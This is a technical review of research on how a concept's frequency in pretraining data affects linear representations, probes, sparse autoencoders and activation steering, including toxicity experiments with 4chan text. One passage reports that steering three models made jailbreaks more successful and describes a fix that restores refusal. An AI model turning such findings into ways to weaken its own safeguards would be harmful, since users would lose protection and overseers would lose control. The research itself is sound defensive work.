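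The side effects varied by type of behaviour. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 per cent on average, while social behaviours such as sycophancy got worse by up to 76 per cent in individual cases. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The side effects also depended on the steering method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against claims that had no support in its training data, one method also reduced contradictions of the prompt and another increased them. The model and its concepts were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how each method builds or applies its vector.

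Siu and colleagues offer superposition as a candidate explanation and say plainly that their data can't establish it. They didn't measure overlaps between directions.

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) provides more direct evidence about geometry. Li and Kasneci deliberately chose three behaviours that are among the easiest to steer: accepting correction, seeking power and describing oneself as self-aware. They steered each in three models and tried seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get harmful answers). They then looked for a single direction to remove from each steering vector so that the model would refuse harmful requests again and still show the steered behaviour, without refusing more harmless requests.

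| Average share of attacks that succeeded | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering, usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering, learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Steering made all three models easier to attack, even though none of the steered behaviours involved answering harmful requests. Removing the learned direction cancelled nearly all of this harm and kept between 88 and 113 per cent of the intended effect on average. This agrees with the derivation for steering, in which a developer can turn the steering vector away from a neighbouring direction and still move the target. Removing the usual refusal direction helped much less, so the choice of neighbour matters. Li and Kasneci point to earlier evidence that models represent refusal along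 several directions.

The linear derivation predicts that reversing the steering reverses its side effects. This was roughly true in the Qwen models, where steering the other way generally made attacks less successful. In Llama, strong steering in *either* direction made most kinds of attack more successful, which overlap with a single direction can't explain. One possible cause is that rescaling the activations after strong steering either way weakens everything else in them.

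Developers can also limit side effects by steering only when needed. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, which applies the push only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, this kept the full effect of strong steering, with side effects close to those of a much more cautious setting. It worked poorly for bias because prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary prompts, so the method often applied the push when it shouldn't have. A concept that separates badly from ordinary text after filtering would probably cause the same problem.

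## How often a fact must appear before a linear representation is found

A probe or a steering vector needs a direction, and a language model may not form one for everything it learns. The best measurements of how this depends on frequency concern facts, because researchers can count how often a fact's two terms appear together in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares these counts, for 24 kinds of fact, with how well a linear formula could replace the model's recall.

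### A linear formula for a relation

A factual relation links subjects to objects, as "plays the instrument" links Miles Davis to the trumpet. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it forms an activation vector $s$ for the name in a middle layer. In the final layer it forms a vector $o$ at the last word, from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation between the two is non-linear. A *linear relational embedding* replaces it with one matrix and one vector:

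$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

$$W = \text{average of } \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}, \qquad b = \text{average of } \left(F(s,c) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\,s\right)$$

Here $F$ is the model's computation and $c$ is the rest of the prompt. The derivative is a matrix that shows how much each entry of $o$ changes when an entry of $s$ changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues averaged it over eight subjects per relation, each in a prompt with five solved examples. The average tends to understate the slope, so they multiplied it by a number $\beta$ chosen for each relation.

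Almost any smooth function is roughly linear near a single point, so a formula that works for one musician shows little. A formula averaged over eight musicians is better evidence if it also works for the others. Hernandez and colleagues, who developed this use of the method in 2024, found that such averages worked for over 80 per cent of pairs of countries and their largest cities, but for under 30 per cent of pairs of stars and their constellations.

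Two scores measure the formula's quality. *Faithfulness* is how often the formula and the model predict the same object. It can be misleadingly high early in training, when a model may give the same answer to nearly every question. *Causality* is how often an edit based on the formula changes the model's answer to a chosen alternative. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the experimenter subtracts Davis's $o$ from a guitarist's, multiplies the difference by an approximate inverse of $W$, and adds the result to $s$. Causality therefore tests steering, and Merullo and colleagues rely on it more than on faithfulness. They chose the layer and the form of the inverse by searching for good causality scores, so the scores show roughly the best the method can do.

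### Counting two trillion tokens

Merullo and colleagues used three models with public training data. OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B were trained on Dolma, and GPT-J was trained on the Pile. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms. They could rebuild the training batches in order, so they counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J they had to count within whole documents, which gives slightly higher totals.

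Earlier work found that, for factual relations, co-occurrence is a good proxy for statements of the fact, even though a passage can contain "France" and "Paris" without stating that Paris is the capital of France.

They also tested eight OLMo checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), taken between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count and 0.59 for the object's. Co-occurrence therefore predicts linearity better than the frequency of either term alone.

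Merullo and colleagues treat a relation as nearly linear if its causality is above 0.9. Average causality passed that level at roughly these counts:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,000 |

Some relations were nearly linear at lower counts. The smallest model needed the most examples. This fits the idea that larger models can learn from fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

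The OLMo thresholds held at every stage of training. A pair that reaches 1,000 co-occurrences within 41 billion tokens appears about once every 41 million tokens, while one that takes 2 trillion tokens appears about once every 2 billion. Relations at both extremes tended to be linear once they had passed the threshold, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Gu and colleagues found that share could matter a great deal for invented biographies, but the clearest failure they found was in a model a hundredth the size of OLMo-7B, with far less capacity.

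If the count is what matters, a filter that removes 95 per cent of mentions can be harmless for one relation and damaging for another. It would leave 5,000 of 100,000 co-occurrences, still well above the threshold for OLMo-7B, but only 500 of 10,000, which is below it. Training on a larger corpus with the same filter could then bring the count back up.

Linearity also gives some indication of frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on one model's scores and used it to estimate how often objects appeared in another model's training data. When they trained it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42 per cent for a regression that used only the model's answers and their probabilities. Individual estimates could be far off. The regression estimated that Princess Diana appeared 5,826 times when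 given the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but 131 times when given the fact that she was Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094.

### Stars, food and the gap between knowing and steering

OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars when the prompt contained five solved examples, but edits based on the linear formula for the same relation worked only 44 per cent of the time (its causality score). A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the whole corpus, far below the threshold.

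This is the study's closest case to what critics of filtering fear, but it isn't evidence of crowding because Merullo and colleagues did not measure how far any directions overlap. The model may have stored each star as a separate fact, with no single matrix that covers them all. If so, it could still have a clean direction for "Orion", since a relational embedding has to map many subjects to many objects, which is harder than having one direction for one concept. Or eight stars may have been too few to estimate the matrix well. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. Only one other of the 24 relations, which links products to companies, had accuracy far above its causality, and it was also rare.

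For the relation between foods and their countries of origin, by contrast, causality was 65 per cent at one point in training while accuracy was only 42 per cent. Edits could produce a chosen country more often than the model could name the right one unaided, so the model had a usable representation even though most of its answers were wrong. Merullo and colleagues also found that formulas estimated from questions the model got wrong worked about as well as those estimated from questions it got right.

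Such gaps mostly closed with training. In the final OLMo-7B model, causality and accuracy differed by 11 per cent on average.

### Why the thresholds don't transfer to deception

For several reasons, these findings don't show that a developer can steer a concept such as deception or toxicity once a model has seen a few thousand examples of it. In the invented corpus from the first section, half a billion toxic tokens survive the filter, or about 500,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If a few thousand examples were enough, nearly any filter would be harmless.

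The thresholds are averages over all the pairs in a relation, so we cannot infer from them how many times any single pair must appear. For example, if a relation has 100 pairs, and one appears 91,000 times while the other 99 appear 100 times each, the average is 1,009. The relation passes the threshold for OLMo-7B even though nearly all its pairs are rare.

The study is also observational, and relations that are common in text differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. The names of countries and capitals, for example, are common words that a model could learn to represent well for many other reasons, and nearly every country has one capital. Star names are unusual words that may split into several tokens. Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions because retraining models on altered data would cost too much.

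Finally, no pair of words can be counted to measure how often deception appears in training data. A text can describe a fraud without using the word "deceive", or define the word without describing anyone who deceives. Commonsense relations raise the same difficulty. One links "researching history" to "historian", and a text can make that connection clear without using both phrases. When Merullo and colleagues added eight commonsense relations, the correlation between frequency and causality fell to 0.42. This may mean that frequency matters less for such relations, or that co-occurrence is a poor measure of their frequency.

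### Why frequency might produce linearity

The oldest theory concerns static word embeddings, an earlier technology that gives each word one fixed vector. Some relations in these embeddings are a constant step, so that adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" lands near "queen". Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked out when this happens, using a statistic they call co-occurrence shifted pointwise mutual information:

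$$\text{csPMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)^2}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other. Suppose the vectors reproduce the corpus's co-occurrence statistics exactly and some further conditions hold. Then a set of word pairs shares one constant step if and only if the csPMI is the same for every pair and any two pairs meet two requirements: the csPMI of their first words equals that of their second words, and the statistics of all four words lie in a plane.

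This theorem does not require the pairs to be common. If a filter randomly removes 95 per cent of all passages about a topic, and the topic's words appear nowhere else, then $p(x,y)$, $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ all fall by the same factor and csPMI does not change. But if the filter removes 95 per cent of the joint mentions of some pairs and leaves the others intact, while the individual words stay common elsewhere, csPMI falls by about 6 for the affected pairs only. By comparison, the standard deviation of csPMI was only about 0.6 among the capitals that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested.

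Frequency enters through error. Real embeddings reproduce the statistics imperfectly, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found larger errors for rarer pairs in vectors trained on Wikipedia. Their tests of word analogies included these:

| Relation | Median co-occurrences | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and state | 4,483 | 2.98 | 74.4% |
| Country and capital (common countries) | 3,436.5 | 0.35 | 95.4% |
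| Adjective and superlative | 100.5 | 2.69 | 75.7% |
| Adjective and adverb | 46 | 1.99 | 50.0% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 4.01 | 9.2% |

Accuracy was slightly higher for superlatives than for cities and states, even though superlatives appeared less than a fortieth as often. Frequency therefore doesn't fully explain accuracy, although capitals and currencies alone would suggest that it does. Across all the relations, accuracy had a correlation of −0.70 with the variance of co-occurrence shifted pointwise mutual information (csPMI), as the theorem would suggest.

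Some of that variance comes from small samples. A count of $n$ has a sampling variance of about $n$, which adds roughly $4/n$ to the variance of csPMI. For a typical currency pair, this accounts for about 0.2 of the observed 4.0. Pairs rarer than the median add more, but much of the spread probably reflects real differences in how texts mention each country's money.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) criticizes the theorem, arguing that typical embeddings have far too few dimensions for exact reproduction and that the theorem's assumptions imply a property of the co-occurrence matrix that real data lacks. The current version of Ethayarajh and colleagues' paper states its assumptions more fully and describes some of them as idealized.

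In another theory, the number of times the pair appears together matters less. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) models each word as a set of attributes, such as royal and female, that independently affect which words appear near it. The constant steps then come from patterns across the whole vocabulary. They remained when the researchers removed the co-occurrences between the words in an analogy, such as "king" with "man" and "queen" with "woman". If language models behave similarly, a filter could delete every direct statement of a relation and the remaining text could still produce its linear structure.

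Static embeddings lack the many layers of a language model. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied next-token prediction directly, using a simplified model where each concept is either on or off. The context determines some concepts and leaves others unknown, and the next token depends on all of them. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", royalty is determined but gender isn't, so "king" and "queen" are both possible. A concept is represented linearly if switching it on moves the output vector in the same direction regardless of the other concepts.

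Jiang and colleagues give two routes to linearity. In the first, the model has learned the same odds for the concept in every context that doesn't determine whether it is present. The difference vectors are then parallel, apart from components that the theorem sets aside. This condition requires the odds to be constant but not high, although Merullo and colleagues describe it as frequency-based. A concept present in one case in a thousand meets it as well as one present in half of cases, provided that its odds don't vary with the other concepts.

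The second route to a linear representation is gradient descent. When the context determines a concept's value, the model has to push the probability of the wrong value towards zero, which requires ever larger dot products. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this problem, the concept's difference vectors all converge to the same direction as training continues indefinitely. A rare concept contributes fewer useful updates, so its vectors may be further from that limit when training stops. Frequency would then matter, although the theorem gives no frequency threshold.

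The simulations can't test the effect of rarity, because they used three to seven concepts whose conditional probabilities all lay between 0.3 and 0.7. The difference vectors had average cosine similarities of about 0.97 or more. In a separate illustration, a model that learned from too narrow a set of contexts used different directions for a concept depending on whether a second concept was on or off. A broader set of contexts separated the two concepts. A data filter that leaves toxic text in only a few contexts could cause the same problem.

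### Rare directions that tools miss

Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear whether linear representations are more prevalent for common concepts or just easier to find with current methods. A method can miss a rare concept's direction even when the model represents it as cleanly as any other.

The simplest cause is a shortage of examples. Suppose a concept has a direction of length one in a space of 1,024 dimensions, with random noise of standard deviation 0.2 along every direction. A developer estimates the direction as the difference between the average activations of $n$ texts with the concept and $n$ without it. The noise in that estimate has a squared length of about $2 \times 1{,}024 \times 0.04 / n$, so the estimate improves only as $n$ grows:

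| Texts in each group | Cosine similarity to the true direction | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.74 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 99% |

The model's representation is the same in every row. A steering vector built this way from eight texts per group would point mostly in irrelevant directions, and a developer might wrongly blame its side effects on entanglement.

Filtering the training data doesn't limit the number of test examples, because a developer can usually collect or write additional toxic sentences for a probe. A shortage of test examples is harder to fix for narrow facts. But such a shortage can't directly explain the pattern Merullo and colleagues found, since they used eight examples for both common and rare relations.

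A low *base rate*, meaning that few of the texts examined contain the concept, can also make a direction hard to detect. Suppose the same direction is known exactly, but only one text in 10,000 contains the concept. A cut-off midway between the average readings for texts with and without the concept catches nearly every real case, but it also flags about 62 texts without the concept for each real case. Raising the cut-off to minimise total errors nearly eliminates these false alarms, but the probe then misses a quarter of the real cases.

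The effect is severe when the signal is weak. If the direction is half as long, a probe is still 89 per cent accurate on a collection that is half positive. In the collection where one text in 10,000 is positive, the cut-off with the fewest errors catches less than 1 per cent of real cases. An experimenter who trained and tested probes on ordinary web text could wrongly conclude that the concept had no direction. Testing every model on the same balanced sets avoids this mistake, though a deployed monitor still has to work at the real base rate.

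### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* searches for directions without labels. It is a small network that takes a model's activation vector $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_m z_m d_m + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each $d_m$ is a dictionary direction, and $z_m$, called a latent, is how strongly the autoencoder uses it. Training lowers the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping most latents at zero, either with a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number to be active. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one concept.

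This objective favours common concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) explains this with a simple model in which feature $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of the inputs. Whenever a feature is present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent of its own, and a smaller amount $\lambda$ if it has one. An autoencoder with $N$ latents therefore minimises the loss by assigning them to the $N$ most frequent features, and a bigger dictionary adds the next most frequent ones. Features that vary continuously can use up many latents. In one simulation with a very common feature of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

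In autoencoders trained on a large commercial language model in 2024, more frequent concepts were more likely to have their own latent. A concept became more likely than not to have one at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of about a billion latents. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs. The model could list them all, so it clearly represented the missing ones in some form, perhaps as combinations of broader latents. But the autoencoders had learned from text much like the model's own training data, so a concept rare in one was also rare in the other, and the correlation between frequency and having a latent could come from either.

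Sparse autoencoders can miss rare features even when the activations contain directions for them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic activations as sparse sums of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The probability that a feature was active ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000. Common and rare features had directions of the same length, drawn in the same way, so neither group was packed more closely together. Yet all four kinds of autoencoder recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Three of them found between 7 and 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth found 43 per cent, although each reconstructed 71 per cent of the variance.

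An autoencoder can miss many features and still reconstruct its input well because some features are active far more often than others. With the range of frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the rarest half for less than 1 per cent.

When every feature was equally common, one kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other three still recovered almost none, so frequency wasn't the only problem. The experiment still shows that a detector can make representation appear to depend strongly on frequency when the underlying geometry does not depend on it.

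In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) write that a latent that is active too rarely during training receives almost no signal to learn from and can stop working permanently. They divide the latents into groups, each with half the target frequency of the one before, so that some can specialise in common concepts such as "cat" and others in rarer ones such as "marmoset". They prove that, under specific conditions, a simpler version of their method recovers every feature in a statistical model they define. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, their method learned more consistent features across training runs than a leading alternative, with comparable reconstruction error.

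*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes mathematically why sparse autoencoders learn rare features slowly. For an isolated feature that is active with probability $\rho$, the average update to its dictionary direction is proportional to $\rho$. The paper's training method divides out this factor, so in theory the autoencoder learns a rare feature as fast as a common one.

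Some results suggest that rarer features can be easier to recover. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder can recover all the true features when they are extremely sparse, if it has enough latents and no two features have directions with a positive cosine similarity. But the proof assumes that all the features are sparse together, whereas a data filter makes only one concept rarer.

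*C2R* (2026) examined latents for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. It measured absorption, in which a more specific latent responds in place of the general one. Rare letters such as Q, J and X showed no more absorption than common ones, and absorption tended to increase slightly with letter frequency (rank correlation 0.40). However, the test covered only 26 letters and one autoencoder, and even Q is common compared with most of the concepts that a safety filter removes.

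More data may help an autoencoder find features more reliably, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder needs more data to learn the same features reliably on every run than to rebuild activations well. If the developer can name the concept, a probe trained on labelled examples usually works better. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and found that probes identified the concepts much more accurately. All four concepts are common, so the comparison doesn't show how far this advantage holds for rare ones.

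### An experiment that could decide

To tell whether a model lacks a direction for a concept or the tool has failed to find it, researchers would have to vary how often the concept appears in the model's training data separately from how often it appears in the tool's training data. They could train copies of a model from the same starting point on corpora that differ only in how many passages concern the concept, say 200, 2,000 and 20,000, with neutral text replacing the missing passages. The passages should come from equally varied sources in each corpus.

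Researchers would then train the same probes on every copy, using the same balanced examples and gradually increasing their number. If the rare concept has a clean direction that is merely hard to estimate, the gap in probe performance between the copies should shrink as examples are added. If the direction is short or crowded, the gap should level off above zero. If the model represents the concept non-linearly, a linear probe should continue to perform poorly while a more flexible one performs well. Researchers would also train two autoencoders on each copy, one on data with the concept at its natural rate and one on data with extra examples of it. If a latent for the concept appeared only in the second autoencoder, that would show that the first had missed something the model already represented.

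The experiment also needs a control for the tools' sensitivity. Researchers could add a known artificial vector to the activations of a few harmless texts, matching how often the rare concept appears and roughly how strongly it is represented in the model copy trained on the most examples of it. If a tool can't find the artificial vector, its failure to find the real concept isn't good evidence that the representation is absent. After this control, researchers would still have to run steering tests.

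An easier check needs no new models. Merullo and colleagues estimated the star formula from eight stars. Researchers could repeat the estimate with many more, and test it on stars left out, to see whether causality rises from 44 per cent towards the model's 84 per cent accuracy. If it did, poor measurement would explain much of the missing linear structure.

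## What happened when toxic text was added to pretraining

Few researchers have trained language models from scratch to test how a concept's frequency affects control over it, because each model is expensive to train. Li and colleagues did so for toxicity, using mixtures of filtered web text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They measured overlap between directions in a toy transformer, then tested probes and steering in models with one billion parameters.

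### Twelve features in four dimensions

The toy transformer learned to continue sequences of symbols generated by three cyclic Markov chains. The chains stepped through the same four symbols by different rules, and each could produce four distinct sequences. Li and colleagues treated each sequence as a feature, which gave 12 features for a residual stream with only four dimensions. They reduced the data from one chain to various fractions of the amount from the others, and trained the four-layer network ten times on each dataset with different random seeds.

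To find the directions, they trained probes to recognise each combination of sequence and last symbol, then averaged the probes' weights over the symbols. If $v_i$ is the resulting direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A feature with one close neighbour therefore scores high even if it is perpendicular to every other feature. The sign does not affect the score because the direction opposite to "polite" could also be the direction of "rude".

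A result known as the Welch bound shows how much twelve directions must overlap in four dimensions. Take $N$ directions of length one in $M$ dimensions, and write all their dot products in an $N \times N$ table. The table has at most $M$ non-zero eigenvalues, and these add up to $N$ because each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when all $M$ are equal, so it is at least $N^2/M$. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table, of which the diagonal contributes $N$. The rest must satisfy

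$$\sum_{i \neq j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \geq \frac{N^2}{M} - N$$

Dividing by the $N(N-1)$ pairs and taking the square root gives a lower limit on the largest overlap:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |v_i \cdot v_j| \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For 12 features in four dimensions this is $\sqrt{8/44}$, or 0.43, which Li and colleagues give as the minimum average entanglement. No arrangement reaches it, because every pair of directions would have to overlap equally, and in four dimensions at most six directions can do that. In the best arrangement of 12 directions, the largest overlap is 0.5.

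The trained networks were much more crowded than that. Features from the two generators with full data had an average entanglement of around 0.8. The rare features' entanglement started higher and fell sharply towards that level as their data grew. Twelve random directions in four dimensions would average about 0.84, so even the common features were only slightly better separated than random directions.

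This result supports the claim that rarity causes overlap. It comes from a transformer trained to predict the next symbol, which is closer to a language model than networks that only reconstruct their input. But only one sequence occurs at a time, and toy networks tend to store features that don't occur together as opposite pairs. These pairs count as fully entangled but interfere little, so a score of 0.8 may overstate the harm. Li and colleagues didn't steer the toy network, so the experiment doesn't show whether the features with less data were harder to control.

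### Mixing forum posts into web text

In the larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with the Olmo-1B design on mixtures of C4 and 4chan posts. Every mixture contained the same amount of clean text from C4, while the share of 4chan posts rose from zero to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points. The total therefore grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different seeds.

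The smallest addition was about a billion tokens of forum text. Developers deciding how strictly to filter choose between much smaller shares, such as the 1 per cent and 0.05 per cent in the first section's invented corpus. The experiment included no models in that range, so it is better evidence about adding a lot of toxic text than about filtering a little less strictly.

Adding toxic forum text did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed between 51 and 52 per cent. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, rose from 31.2 per cent with no forum text to 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent forum text, then fell to 31.4 per cent at the highest share. The models' yes-or-no judgements of whether a text was toxic kept improving as the share of forum text increased.

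### Slightly better probes

Li and colleagues compared probes only for the models trained with no forum text and with 25 per cent forum text. Each model has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads that separately copy information between tokens. For each of the 384 heads, they trained a linear probe on its activations for 8,960 texts from Toxigen, a dataset of statements about 13 demographic groups, holding out a fifth of the texts for validation.

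The model trained on forum text had higher average accuracy across heads, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points for the gain. More usefully, it also had more heads with high accuracy. Steering acts only on the most accurate heads, so a modest average gain could still matter.

The interval is narrower than the evidence justifies. All the heads in a model come from the same training run, and all the probes were tested on the same 1,792 validation texts. The interval describes variation between heads, so it can't show whether another pair of training runs would give the same gain. For a single head, the sampling error from 1,792 texts is about one percentage point, as large as the average gain.

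Li and colleagues also trained probes on a different set of online comments and checked which output tokens lay closest to the toxicity direction in each model's most accurate layer. Among the nearest 50, they counted about 6 toxic tokens in the clean model and 11 in the model pretrained with added toxic text. This matters for steering because, in Billa's experiments, concepts that lined up with output tokens were usually easier to steer. But the comparison rests on one list of 50 tokens per model, and the counts depend on what a reader considers toxic.

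Neither test measures entanglement. The abstract describes toxicity in the larger models as "less entangled", but Li and colleagues computed the entanglement measure only in the toy transformer. The probes could equally have improved because the toxicity direction grew longer while its overlaps with other concepts stayed the same. Researchers could test the second link in the argument directly by measuring the overlap between toxicity and a fixed set of other concepts, such as anger, politics and informal style, in models trained on each of the six mixtures.

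### Steering at equal cost

To steer the models, Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along probe directions while the model generates text. They chose the 30 heads with the best probes and set the strength to 4, 8 or 12, which they call weak, medium and strong. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and another 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. They measured damage to general ability by the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text.

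| Model | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum text | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum text | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% forum text | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

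The forum text made the model more toxic without steering. When steered, however, the model with 10 per cent forum text was less toxic than the clean model at every steering strength and on both sets of prompts.

The same strong steering, however, raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the other model's by 0.61. An increase of 0.61 means the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token falls by nearly half. A model may also score low for toxicity because its text has stopped making sense.

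The same strength setting may also shift activations by different amounts in different models. In the original version of inference-time intervention, the shift is the strength multiplied by the standard deviation of the activations along the steering direction. If Li and colleagues kept that rule, a model with a stronger toxicity signal would get a larger shift at the same setting.

A fairer comparison holds the loss constant. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the model with forum text scores 8.19 on Toxigen and the clean model 19.82. On Real Toxicity Prompts the clean model does slightly better, 13.33 against 14.28, though its loss is also slightly higher. Interpolating between the published settings gives estimates at exactly equal loss:

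| Loss | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% forum text | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

The advantage on Toxigen is large throughout. On Real Toxicity Prompts, it is about four points when steering is weak and almost disappears by the time the loss reaches 2.85.

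Whether that counts against the hypothesis depends on whether the hypothesis is about steerability or the final output. Steerability is the change in behaviour for a given drop in ability, and the forum text increased it on both sets of prompts. On Real Toxicity Prompts, at a loss of 2.85, steering reduced the toxicity score to 31 per cent of its original value in the model with forum text and to 47 per cent in the clean model. But the model with forum text started at 46 and the clean model at 31, so most of the extra reduction only offset the toxicity that the forum text had added. A developer who cares about the final output would have gained little on these prompts.

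Li and colleagues also picked the 10 per cent model because it had the lowest toxicity on Toxigen after steering, and then reported its results on the same dataset. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the chosen model's performance, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 13 points or more.

### Why Toxigen improved more

This may be partly because Toxigen was also used to train the probes. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy on Toxigen texts and apparently steered along the same probe directions. A direction learned from one dataset may work less well on other kinds of text.

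The choice of examples can make a large difference to steering, even in the same model. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built refusal vectors from seven safety datasets, using 128 refused and 128 answered requests from each. They then measured the share of test prompts for which at least one steering strength could reverse the model's behaviour. Depending on the dataset, this share ranged from 73 to 99 per cent in Tülu-3-8B and from 67 to 96 per cent in a Llama model, both with eight billion parameters.

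Dataset choice alone can't explain the gap between the clean model and the model trained with forum text, because Li and colleagues presumably used Toxigen for both. The match must also have helped one model more than the other, possibly because of the forum posts' topics. The posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where much of the abuse targets ethnic and sexual minorities, the same kinds of groups targeted in Toxigen's toxic statements. The model trained on these posts may have learned to represent group hatred particularly well, but the profanity and threats that other prompts draw out less well.

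Researchers could check this without training a new model by building the steering directions from general online comments and repeating both tests. If the topics explain the result, the advantage on Toxigen should shrink.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and preference training

The forum text also made the model respond better to a plain instruction. Li and colleagues put a request for respectful and unbiased text before each prompt. The clean model's toxicity score fell from 41.40 to 32.12 on Toxigen, but only from 31.15 to 31.00 on Real Toxicity Prompts. The model with 10 per cent forum text fell to 29.07 and 24.84, below the clean model on both, although without the instruction it had scored well above the clean model. Both models had a loss of 2.62 with the instruction, so the comparison needs no adjustment for loss.

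Two earlier methods, tested for comparison, label the training data for toxicity and then ask the model for non-toxic text. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence labelling it as toxic or non-toxic. On Toxigen they scored 22.02 and 18.99, close to the 16.25 of the 10 per cent model under weak steering. They did much worse than that model on Real Toxicity Prompts, scoring 28.32 and 30.09 against 20.09, and their losses were also higher, at 2.71 and 2.73 against 2.65.

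Li and colleagues found further evidence using two standard forms of later training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. They used general instruction and preference datasets, not focused specifically on toxicity.

| Forum text | Fine-tuning: Toxigen | Fine-tuning: Real Toxicity Prompts | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: Real Toxicity Prompts | DPO: loss |
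|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

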